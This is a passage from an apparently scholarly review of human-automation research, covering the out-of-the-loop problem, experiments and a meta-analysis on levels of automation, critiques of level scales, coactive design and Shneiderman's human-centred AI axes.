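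Norman supported this with a report from an airline crew who had a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The flight engineer mentioned that one tank was losing fuel although the engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right because the autopilot was compensating for the growing imbalance. All three crew members could see the wheel, but nobody noticed it moving until the engineer spoke. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, where the flight engineer also failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report. Feedback in Norman's sense therefore has to attract attention as well as be visible.

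Norman's other piece of evidence involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer had warned him that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied anyway. Norman took the case to show that people can lose track of a flight even without automation. It also weakens his comparison, since a human colleague can be as silent as an autopilot. He answered that a crew following normal call-and-response procedures would have discovered the problem, so airlines have to cultivate good feedback between people too.

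Norman also explained that designers neglect feedback because the automation doesn't need it. A designer assigned to keep an aircraft level has finished once it stays level, so reports to the crew seem like an extra. The crew needs them only because the automation will eventually encounter a condition it can't handle. Norman attributed the problem to machines with "an intermediate level of intelligence", which can take over a person's work but can't deal with every abnormality or discuss what they are doing. He wanted designers to make such machines either less or more intelligent.

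### What a designer should change

The two diagnoses overlap. Bainbridge also complained that automatic control can hide a failure until it is too late to recover, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But her argument also implies that designers should reconsider who does which task and how people keep the skills to do theirs. Operators might control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator. If stopping the plant is cheap and safe, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

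Norman's approach would let a designer keep the same division of work and change what the automation tells the crew. His ideal autopilot would report that it was correcting more than usual, early enough for the crew to investigate. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build this in general. A programmer could easily add a warning for one known problem, such as a steadily turning wheel, but the next problem would involve a different system. Single-threshold alarms were already irritating and distracting crews.

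On the China Airlines flight, Norman's diagnosis seems better. The captain had shown on 11 of his initial simulator flights that he could handle an engine failure, and he had more than three minutes to act. A plain message about the wheel might well have been enough. At Columbus, more feedback from the autopilot would have added little, because it was flying its part of the approach accurately. A low-speed warning might have helped, but so would regular practice at flying instrument approaches without relying on the autopilot. A designer needs both diagnoses, because a person has to notice the trouble and then be able to deal with it.

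The remedies can also fail the way automation does. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Alarms are an example. Strauch writes that when an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms reached the control room almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators and their supervisors mistook them for signs of a gap in the flow. They twice started the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil into the river.

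### How a better machine can make a worse system

A short calculation shows how these effects could combine. Suppose that a machine fails now and then, and that each failure does harm unless a person notices it and handles it properly. Then:

mean time between unhandled failures = mean time between machine failures ÷ share of failures the person misses

"Misses" here includes failures that the person notices and then handles badly, so faded skill counts as well as wandering attention. The following numbers are invented:

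| Machine | Mean time between machine failures | Share missed | Mean time between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 hours | 5% | 200 hours |
| Middling | 50 hours | 30% | about 167 hours |
| Very good | 1,000 hours | 60% | about 1,667 hours |

In 10,000 hours of use, the poor machine fails 1,000 times and the person misses 50 of the failures. The middling machine fails only 200 times, but the person misses 60 because they are six times as likely to miss each one. The system as a whole is therefore worse, even though the machine is five times as reliable. The very good machine fails 10 times and the person misses 6.

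The dip depends on the assumption that people miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. Bainbridge's account of monitoring supports this, as do the vigilance experiments in which observers detected a smaller share of rare signals. But the share missed also has to grow faster than the machine's reliability, at least for a while, and neither source shows that it does. The dip appears only if people miss more than 25% of the middling machine's failures. If they missed 15%, the result would be about 333 hours, with no dip.

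The dip also has a limit, because a machine that fails less than once in 200 hours does better than the poor machine even if nobody is watching. With these numbers, the danger lies in machines that fail once every 10 to 200 hours. A manufacturer that improves its product step by step could spend years in that range, and each new version would still do better in tests of the machine alone.

A designer could remove the dip by keeping people from missing more failures as failures become rarer. For the middling machine, an alarm that halved the share of missed failures would bring it down to 15%. Making failures obvious when they happen would also help, as would an automatic shutdown that leaves the person nothing urgent to do. Regular manual control or simulator practice would reduce the number of failures that people notice but handle badly. Bainbridge advised against making the machine fail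 on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

The machine in the middle of this table has middling reliability, which is different from a middle level of automation. All three machines could be at the same level on the ten-step scale, such as level 7, where the computer acts and then reports. The size of the dip depends on how often the machine fails and how well the person can catch the failures.

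## What experiments found at intermediate levels (1995–2026)

Kaber and Endsley recommended the middle levels because they expected these levels to keep people involved. Someone who still chooses between options or carries out actions should understand the situation better than someone who only watches, and so take over faster and better when the automation fails. Since the 1990s, experimenters have tested this by giving people the same simulated task at several levels of automation, often making the automation fail partway through.

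The hypothesis and the claim that the middle levels are the hardest to design can both be true, because the experiments compare finished designs and don't measure how hard they were to produce. The experiments also don't test a machine that needs no human. At the level experimenters call "full automation", the machine does the whole task until it breaks down and the participant has to take over, so this is still an extreme way of sharing the work. If an intermediate level does better, it makes better use of a person who has to be there anyway. A machine that could handle its own failures might outperform both.

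### Choosing, acting and watching

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

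Several causes could have produced this, including inattention, complacency, fading skill and poorer feedback. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. This differs from the lapses of attention that Mackworth studied. A person can watch the right display the whole time and still not work out what it means, because the machine has already done that. If Endsley and Kiris are right, an alarm that draws the person's eyes back to the display solves only part of the problem.

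*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the 1999 test of the ten-level taxonomy, helps to separate the effects of automating different functions. Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Automating implementation helped most in normal operation, but people who no longer did that work themselves recovered worse after a failure. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly.

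In this task, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. This is some of the most direct evidence in these experiments that shared tasks are hard to design. Sharing adds a second source of ideas, but the person then has to read and compare the computer's options as well as think of others.

The recovery result also shows why a level number may predict little. Implementation was the function that mattered after a failure, and level 4 of the taxonomy involves the person in it more than level 3 does. Across all the levels, performance after a failure had almost no consistent relation to rank.

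In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested levels of automation on a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. Higher levels generally went with somewhat better performance while the automation worked and lower workload, but also with less situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. This is closer to a simple trade-off than the 1999 result, even though two of the researchers worked on both experiments. The effect of a level evidently depends on the task as well as on how work is divided between the person and the machine.

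### The decision to fire

People in these experiments did one task. Pilots and plant operators usually have several, and can use the attention that automation frees for something else. Hancock (2013) tested this in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* with 12 pilots who had from just under 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience.

Each pilot had three jobs in a flight simulator. They followed a path through the sky, corrected five lights and four gauges when one went out of range, and attacked ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres or pyramids, and each shape required its own weapon. Hancock automated only the targeting:

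| Condition | Computer's part in targeting | Pilot's part in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | Finds and identifies the target, selects the weapon and fires |
| Partial automation | Finds and identifies the target | Checks the target and weapon, and decides whether to fire |
| Full automation | Finds and identifies the target, selects the weapon and fires | Watches, and afterwards reports how many targets the system destroyed correctly |

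Pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation, next best under partial automation and least accurately by hand. (The average errors printed in the text, 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, contradict this order and seem to have been swapped.) Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than under full automation (3.81 seconds), though neither time differed significantly from manual trials. The differences between partial and full automation in accuracy and response time both only just reached statistical significance.

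Hancock concluded that pilots should keep the final decision to fire. His measurements don't settle the question, because full automation produced the best results on the task that pilots treat as most important, and he acknowledged how hard it is to weigh a fraction of a second on one task against accuracy on another. He also argued that society still holds the pilot responsible for what the weapon hits, so full automation leaves the pilot with responsibility but no control. He expected this to raise workload. The pilots' workload ratings showed no difference, but the manual trials lasted four minutes and the automated ones six, which may have hidden a difference.

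The experiment was a weak test of recovery. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of six targets. Under full automation, the pilots only had to notice the error, which they did with one exception, and nobody had to resume the whole targeting job after a breakdown. The system also got one target in six wrong within six minutes, so it was far less reliable than the machines that make people complacent.

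### Eighteen experiments together

By 2014, some experiments had found a trade-off, others had found none, and still others had found an advantage for the middle levels. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey therefore pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As automation increases, people perform better and have less work while it functions, but they lose situation awareness and perform worse when it fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens explained the name "lumberjack effect" with the phrase "the higher the tree, the harder it falls".

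To compare experiments that used different scales, the four researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which combines how many stages of a task are automated with how fully each one is automated. The seabed valve system with automatic diagnosis has a higher degree than the one with human diagnosis because it is more automated at two stages and equally automated at the other two. The method can't rank two systems if one automates diagnosis more and the other automates decisions more, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

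They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each result. It compares every pair of conditions in an experiment. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation:

τ = (*R* − *F*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*))

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *R* the number in which the result rises with automation, *F* the number in which it falls, and *T* the number in which it ties. A value of +1 means the result rises at every step, and −1 means it falls at every step. The researchers treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie.

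τ can be strongly negative even when the intermediate levels don't differ from one another. Suppose an experiment has five conditions, which make ten pairs. People recover best after working manually and worst after full automation, and the three levels in between tie. Then *F* is 7 and *T* is 3, so τ = −7/√70, or −0.84. The meta-analysis gives that value for Endsley and Kiris, for both recovery and situation awareness, although other patterns would produce it too. Given the pattern above, one reader could correctly report that intermediate levels beat full automation, and another that automation makes recovery worse. The intermediate levels would then be a compromise, with no evidence that they are the best point on the scale.

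The averages across experiments were:

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best-supported finding. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance at higher degrees of automation. Findings on situation awareness were more mixed, with five experiments showing a loss, four no relation and two a gain. Workload fell in six experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, which is hard to reconcile with their report of lower workload when the computer selected the options.

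These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. A pilot who needs half a second longer to recover and one who loses the aircraft could contribute the same value. Even so, the four researchers found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so they doubted the simple advice that medium levels are best.

The researchers proposed a boundary between automation that supports analysis and automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In six experiments that compared the two, the average correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. For the seabed valve, the boundary lies between a computer that reports where the leak is and one that chooses which valve to close. The researchers suggested that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation. They advised that people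 keep some part in both decisions and actions if recovery is a serious concern.

However, the −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others have no figure for performance after a breakdown. The two figures are −0.82 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch co-authored both studies. The explanation also fits poorly with the 1999 experiment, in which situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the options. Designers have good reason to be careful at the boundary, but two experiments can't establish it as a general threshold.

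The meta-analysis also provided little evidence for or against Norman's argument that better feedback could solve the problem without changing the division of work. The researchers found no effect of display design, but they had too few experiments to rule one out. In his 2021 talk, Wickens linked an experiment on an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers to the benefits of making automation transparent, so he did not regard the trade-off as determined by the level of automation alone.

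### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the results might hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours but not for complex professional work. They also suggested that the field consider abandoning the scales.

Only four of the experiments used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning found that routine performance rose with automation in one of the four, fell in another and showed no significant relation in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a significant loss.

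That is a fair warning about the evidence but weak evidence against the trade-off. One of the three studies had six participants and another had three in each automation condition, so only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. The experiment with a clear routine benefit put airline pilots in a realistic simulator, and the meta-analysis cites it as an example of the complete trade-off. But the table in the meta-analysis has no figure for those pilots' performance after a breakdown, so they aren't included in the average for recovery.

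In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test of eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the work, a valve failed to close.

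Crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the experiment showed no effect on their workload or on their performance during the failure. The trade-off predicts that more automation lowers all three.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a plant valve broke while the procedure system kept working. They would have expected the procedure system to stop or recommend a wrong step, so that the crew had to manage without it or catch its mistake. A working aid could well help people deal with a broken valve. A table in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 paper gives this objection some support, because it previews what appears to be the same experiment and lists the performance result under routine work.

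But a plant fault is relevant to the out-of-the-loop problem. On the China Airlines flight, too, the engine failed while the autopilot kept working. An experiment with a broken valve can test whether automation makes people slow to notice trouble in the process, but not whether they can manage without the automation, which the nine experiments on breakdowns in the meta-analysis measured.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues objected that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They preferred to ask operators about the current state of the process during the task. Their objection seems strong, because Endsley and Kiris linked a lack of current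 knowledge to slow decisions after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance. A rough calculation supports this. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation would take about 34 crews. The small sample can explain why the experimenters found no effect on failure performance, but not why measured situation awareness went up.

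Another objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether better routine work came with worse recovery. A further objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to what the operators said. When the experimenters asked them directly about being out of the loop, their answers followed the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted them because the performance measures showed no such effect. The operators might simply share the common belief that automation makes people passive, but they might also have noticed a problem that eight crews were too few to show in performance.

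In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and said that Wickens and colleagues had misrepresented part of their study. They kept their conclusion and still cautioned designers that evidence for the trade-off in complex work was lacking. Wickens and colleagues had called its application to such work an open question. The two positions differ less in practice than their tone suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning would wait for a demonstration with professionals before using the trade-off to predict what professionals will do, while Wickens and colleagues would not discard it based on this experiment.

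### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would have the automation itself fail in a way that matters to the task. The aid might stop giving advice to some participants and give wrong advice to others, since working without advice and noticing bad advice require different abilities. Skraaning and Jamieson have since proposed a taxonomy of automation failures, which includes broken hardware, faulty inputs, flawed logic and poor interaction with people. It could help experimenters specify which kind of failure they mean, but nobody has shown that people respond differently to each kind.

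The failure would also have to surprise people. In the nuclear experiment, each crew went through four scenarios, all involving a valve that stayed open. After the first, a crew might well have been looking for another. Testing the same people at every level requires fewer participants, but it makes the later failures less surprising.

Giving each crew only one failure would require more licensed nuclear crews than most countries could spare. Suppose the experimenters compare manual work, automated analysis and automated decisions, with separate crews at each level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two levels, they would need about 64 crews per level, or 192 in all. For a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, they would still need about 78 in all.

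Even a clear result would not tell a designer which level to choose, because that depends on how often the automation fails. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it fails, *B* the benefit of more automation in a normal case, and *C* its extra cost in a failure. More automation is worthwhile on average if:

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*)

For example, if automation saves two seconds each time it works and adds a minute each time it fails, it saves time overall as long as it fails less than once in 31 decisions. (These numbers are invented.) If a failure could destroy the plant, the loss is far larger and the acceptable failure rate far lower. The loss may also grow as failures become rarer and people become less ready for them. An experiment would therefore have to measure actual gains and losses at several failure rates, and rank correlations don't provide those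 measurements.

Laboratory conditions could bias the results in either direction. Failures every few minutes keep participants suspicious, so the experiments may understate complacency. But students with a few hours of training may struggle to take over a task that a professional would find routine, which would exaggerate the harm from automation. Realistic experiments would need experienced people and long periods without failures.

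Researchers disagree about how well measures of situation awareness track performance. In 2024 de Winter and Eisma criticised the field's concepts as invalid, partly because Bakdash and colleagues had claimed that these measures correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a reply in defence of the field, accuses de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking evidence and disputes the work by Bakdash and colleagues. Until this disagreement is resolved, neither the gain in the nuclear control room nor the losses in the laboratory can replace a direct measure of how well people recover.

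To work around the shortage of experts, researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. That research did not compare levels of automation, but a test of the trade-off could follow the same plan. Researchers could test a large group of novices, each facing one unexpected failure, to see how recovery varies with the level of automation. They could then test a smaller group of experienced operators to see whether the differences persist.

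## The case against the scales and the methods offered instead (2002–2026)

Experiments on intermediate levels are based on the assumption that a level describes a system well enough to predict how people will perform with it. Several researchers have disputed this since 2002. They are not entirely independent of one another, since David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, co-wrote three of the main papers. Their objections usually appear together, but they are separate arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

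### Automation changes the work

Lists like Fitts's later became known as MABA-MABA lists, a name Hollnagel and Dekker trace to the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that such lists can't help people and automation coordinate, because they are based on the assumption that a machine can replace one worker without otherwise changing the job. But people change their skills and routines to fit the machine. When a computer starts proposing which seabed valve to close, the operator who used to make that choice alone has the new task of judging the proposal.

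Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, give the example of a household robot whose owner no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and correct it. They also cite what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, under which people use any improvement to do more work, or to do it faster, so their workload doesn't fall as promised.

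Military drones seem to fit this law. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that planners had expected to run 20 standing patrols for reconnaissance. Demand then grew to 85 round-the-clock patrols with a wider purpose, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The board used this as an example of demand exceeding a system's designed capacity. But because the number of patrols and the mission both changed, the case doesn't show how much of the extra work came from the automation itself.

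The argument shows that a designer can't work out the operator's new job by subtracting the automated tasks from the old one, but it doesn't follow that deciding who does what is useless. The trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found across 18 experiments suggests that the division of work predicts something about how people adapt, at least in simple tasks. A designer can still allocate functions, provided someone then describes the resulting job and tests it with the people who will do it.

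### Two meanings of autonomy

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that a single scale of autonomy mixes two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage by itself. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. The two can come apart, and each combination brings its own difficulty:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | People trust the machine with more than it can do | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
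| **Low self-directedness** | People carry most of the burden | People make too little use of the machine |

NASA's early Mars rovers belong in the bottom right. They could do more by themselves, but NASA limited them because a failure would have been so costly, and a large team of engineers directed them in detail.

Under this distinction, a higher number in this part of the ten-step list means that the machine has more authority, though people often misread it as meaning that the machine is more capable. Moving the valve system from level 5 to level 7 makes it more self-directed by removing the operator's approval, but doesn't make the computer better at choosing the right valve. Engineers could also halve its rate of wrong diagnoses and leave it at level 5. Anyone who misreads the number may give authority to a computer that can't use it well. This is a weaker criticism of the list itself,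 because Sheridan and Verplank wrote it to describe how people and computers divide decisions, not to grade competence.

Two dimensions aren't enough either. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that self-sufficiency always depends on the task and the situation. A thermostat is quite self-sufficient in a living room, but a typical one would fail outdoors in Antarctica, so a machine has no fixed position on the self-sufficiency axis unless the designer also states the conditions.

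They list seven further objections to levels. One is that the order is inconsistent, as Kaber and Endsley's taxonomy shows. Several others are that levels are incomplete, since they don't make a machine understandable, don't cover teamwork and give software engineers little to build from. Levels do leave these things out, but that is a serious fault only if the designer uses nothing else.

### What a level leaves out about coordination

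The incompleteness matters most when a person and a machine have to coordinate. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that people must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they recognise a need to step in. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, called levels "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex teams of people and machines, largely because levels don't account for interdependence, the ways a person and a machine need each other's information, action or backup to finish a task.

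The 1978 list covers some coordination through its rules on approval, vetoes and reports, but it does not specify what the messages should contain. At level 7, for example, the computer must report what it did. It could satisfy this rule by displaying either "valve closed" or the pressure on both sides of the valve for the next ten minutes, but only the pressure readings would help an operator discover that the valve had not sealed.

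The kind of warning that Norman wanted from autopilots would also have left the autopilot on the China Airlines flight at the same level, so a designer who looked only at the level would have had no reason to add it.

### One label for a whole mission

The Defense Science Board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and the division of work can differ for each function and change as the mission proceeds. For example, no single level describes a flight in which a drone follows its route automatically while an analyst on the ground examines every image, and a pilot then lands the drone by hand.

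Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by a US aviation working group on how airlines use automated flight systems. Several airlines' policies had at first defined levels of automation as a fixed hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, and these didn't fit any single order. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Their experience is better evidence against levels than most of the theoretical objections, because they had tried to work with them.

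The board's argument counts against giving a whole vehicle one level, but not against using a level to describe one function at one moment, which the board itself took to be Sheridan's original purpose. However, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that if researchers use a separate scale for every function and circumstance, they risk describing each system individually without making general predictions.

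The board also objected that the military services had turned the levels into planning roadmaps, with each level a milestone to reach. Developers then worked on the computer functions that the next level required, instead of asking which combination of people and machines would accomplish the mission. In the board's view, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It told the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. But it also thought the department made too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost connection.

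In place of levels, the board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways. First, they would decide which mental tasks the computer should do for each user, from the vehicle's operator to the team leader and the mission commander. They would then repeat this for the start, middle and end of the mission. Finally, they would check five trade-offs, including those between performing optimally in expected conditions and adapting to surprises, and between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies.

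Much of this procedure is function allocation, which Dekker and Woods had said could not improve coordination. The critics agree that a single rank is inadequate, but they disagree on whether designers should keep dividing tasks between people and computers.

### The exchange over Kaber's article

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber, who had helped write the ten-level taxonomy of 1997, along with several responses. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wanted more finely graded models, research closer to real workplace problems, and attention to teamwork and trust as well as to how people process information. Meanwhile he would keep the levels, because they were handy and researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

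Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed the realistic research but doubted that finer grading would help, because more detailed models need more data on human performance. They quoted a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would, and argued that the warning had proved right over the next three decades. They wrote that if the concept itself is faulty, adding detail won't improve its predictions, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

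They also described a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger presented two of the scales, which his technical group had been reviewing for five or six meetings, and asked whether anyone found them useful. Nobody said yes. The response at one workshop proves little about the scales in general, but it undercuts the claim that they are handy.

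Jamieson and Skraaning had faced other questions while planning highly automated nuclear plants. Should operators deal with many separate automatic agents, or with one that represents them all? Should one crew member communicate with the automation privately, or should the whole crew follow the exchange? They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. They were almost as wary of the fashionable alternatives, and warned that a model built on teamwork or trust alone could also narrow a designer's options.

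Sheridan doubted that function allocation could become a science. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected. If he is right, a designer should treat a level as a rough description that may predict poorly.

Endsley defended the framework in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. There is a good case for treating a level as a real design choice. Even without the phrase "level 5", somebody has to decide whether the arm on the seabed waits for approval, and if the designers never discuss it, a programmer will settle it by default. This argument is compatible with much of what Jamieson and Skraaning say, since their main complaint is that levels predict human performance badly.

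### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed procedure among the alternatives. Several of the team worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). The procedure starts from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone. A person or machine that lacks any of these depends on others. Help from others may be essential or only useful.

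Each remedy can create a new need, so designers have to repeat the analysis as the design develops. For example, a blind person who gets a guide dog for navigation then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements of roles, with one party performing each subtask and the others supporting.
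3. Rate each performer's capacity to do the subtask and each supporter's capacity to help.
4. Look for places where help is necessary or useful, and choose which of these relationships to support.
5. For each relationship, work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build something that meets those requirements, then check whether it has disturbed any other relationship.

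The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that the researcher Terrence Fong had built. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one (yellow), and a person could improve its judgement (also yellow). For that help to work, the person must be able to observe the obstacle, the robot must predictably ask before going on, and the person's answer must direct what it does next. Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle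 with a yes-or-no question.

### The seabed valve at level 5 again

Suppose that the valve system is at level 5, so the arm waits for approval, and that signals again take two seconds each way. With invented ratings, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Capacity needed | Computer and arm as performer | Operator as supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the leak | Interpreting pressure readings | Yellow: usually right | Yellow: can check the raw readings |
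| Choose a valve | Knowing what each valve shuts off and whether it works | Yellow: has no repair records | Yellow: may know that valve A jammed last year |
| Turn the handle | Reacting at once to changes in resistance | Green: reacts quickly | Red: sees every change two seconds late |
| Confirm that the valve has closed | Telling a closed valve from a jammed one | Orange: senses only resistance, which rises in both cases | Orange: must look at the handle's position |

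The second row shows a gap in the simplest level 5 system, which has a single approval button. An operator who knows that valve A jams can withhold approval, but then the arm does nothing and the leak continues. The operator also needs a way to choose valve B.

The last row shows a worse problem. The arm turns the handle until the resistance reaches a set limit, but a jammed handle also reaches that limit, so the computer could report that it had closed the valve when it hadn't. The operator can catch this only with a recent picture of the handle.

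In the third row, the operator can't help while the arm is moving, so the engineers have to make it dependable enough to turn the handle alone and to stop safely if something goes wrong.

The designer can now turn these relationships into requirements. They apply in both directions, since the computer also needs to know things about the operator:

| Requirement | For the operator | For the computer |
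|---|---|---|
| Observe | The readings behind the diagnosis, their age, and the handle's position before and after | Whether the operator has received the request |
| Predict | What the arm will do if no answer comes, or if the link fails halfway through a turn | How long an approval remains valid |
| Direct | Choose another valve, stop the arm or reverse it | Call the operator's attention to an unanswered request or a doubtful closure |

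Requiring approval as a safeguard against the computer's mistakes creates new needs, such as a rule for how long an approval lasts. If a new reading moves the suspected leak to another line while the operator's message is on its way down, the computer needs a rule for whether the old approval still counts. The definition of level 5 doesn't include such a rule.

The analysis clearly distinguishes a level 5 vehicle with a single approval button from another level 5 vehicle that meets every requirement in the table. However, it doesn't settle whether to use level 5 or level 6, which still depends on which mistake would do more harm.

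The designer should also limit what the operator receives. Johnson and colleagues aim for only enough information and control to support the chosen relationships, because too much can be as harmful as too little. The acoustic link can carry only a little data, so one sharp still of the handle may be more useful than continuous blurred video.

A full analysis would also consider the operator as performer and the computer as supporter. With four subtasks and two possible performers for each, there are already 16 ways to divide the work. The designer can rate the subtasks one at a time but has to consider them together before dividing the work, because an operator who has located the leak is better prepared to choose the valve.

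### Human control and automation as separate axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a simpler replacement. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the one-dimensional list for the belief that more automation must mean less human control. He put automation on one axis and human control on the other, and urged designers to seek high levels of both for many complex tasks. His example is a device that gives pain medicine to hospital patients:

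| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger for more medicine, and software chooses a suitable dose and explains the limits |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine sets the dose from sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |

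The design at the top right also includes a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices. It is better than the fixed drip on both axes, so one does not always have to fall as the other rises.

The example doesn't show that human control and automation are independent. In the design with low automation, the patient controls the dose, its frequency and the total, within set limits. In the design with high automation, software chooses the dose, so the patient has given up some control and the hospital has gained some. Whether "human control" is equally high in both designs depends on whose control one counts, and the axis doesn't separate patients from staff.

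Automation and human control are also not independent axes when time is short. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and anti-lock brakes act too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, a good display can't give the valve operator control at level 6 if the wait is too short for a veto. Level 7, by definition, gives the operator no control before the computer acts.

The axes are closest to independent when the machine automates something other than what the person wants to control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of a friend, the photographer can tap the screen to correct it. Raising both scores is much harder when the machine automates the same decision the person wants to make.

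Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates, and cites coactive design as an example of that mistake. In practice the two approaches have much the same requirements. He wants machines to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, while Johnson and colleagues want them to be observable, predictable and directable. A designer could follow either approach without deciding whether to call a robot a partner. But coactive design includes a procedure for deriving the requirements of a particular task, while Shneiderman's two axes only indicate a direction. He says researchers still need objective measures of both axes.

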